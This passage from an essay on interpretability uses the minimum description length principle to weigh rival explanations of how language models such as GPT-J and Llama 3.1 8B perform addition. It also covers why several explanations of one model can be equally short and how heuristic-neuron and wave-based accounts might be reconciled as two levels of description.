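Another reply is to choose the simpler of two explanations that are equally accurate. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes this precise. In the form given by *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the total length is

$$L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already has M. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the description length of its behaviour. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies a similar trade-off between length and accuracy to explanations of a network's activity.

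For addition, the result depends heavily on what counts as data. Suppose D is just Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. There are 199 possible answers, so a plain list takes 10,000 × log₂ 199, or about 76,000 bits. Saying that the model adds correctly 98 per cent of the time, and listing the errors, takes about 3,000 bits. An account like the one for GPT-J, with 4,587 neurons and 27 constants for each, needs about 2 million bits at 16 bits per constant. Judged on answers alone, the best explanation is ordinary addition with a list of errors, and the detailed account is worse than no explanation. The data therefore have to include what happens inside the model.

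Suppose D is instead one neuron's input on the same 10,000 sums. Describing it with waves takes 27 × 16 = 432 bits. Describing it with one of about 1,000 rules and a single strength takes roughly 10 + 16 = 26 bits. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an explanation with a fit of R² saves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

bits on each sum. At equal accuracy the rule wins by 406 bits, but that is only 0.04 bits per sum. If the rule has an R² of 0.60, the waves overtake it at about 0.62. With this much data, simplicity only decides near-ties, and the comparison mostly comes down to which description fits better. Both teams studied GPT-J, so researchers could already make this comparison on the same neurons there.

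An explanation's length also depends on the language used to write it. "Ends in 4" is short when written in digits but takes several terms to write in waves. Even in the same language, two explanations can be equally short. If a model has two identical modules that each compute the sum, an explanation that names only the first is as short as one that names only the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar example, in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two minimal explanations. It also notes that many incompatible circuits can remain after selecting for faithfulness and minimality. Méloux and colleagues add that it would be odd to dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

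### Accepting several levels of description

The remaining reply is that an explanation needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an account of addition is good enough if it predicts errors or lets someone reliably change the answer, both of which can now be measured. But meeting this standard doesn't support the claim that the model runs one particular algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise argues that realists, who hold that a network does implement a particular algorithm, need evidence that singles it out.

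Accepting heuristic neurons and circles as two levels of description is reasonable as long as one translates into the other. Researchers can already check this by fitting waves to a neuron's input, using them to predict which sums should make it fire, and comparing the prediction with its heuristic label. If the two agree for most neurons, weighted by their effect on the answer, the accounts describe one mechanism at two levels. But if an influential neuron responds to remainders after division by 7, treating the accounts as two levels would hide a disagreement, because no circle in the helix can produce that rule.
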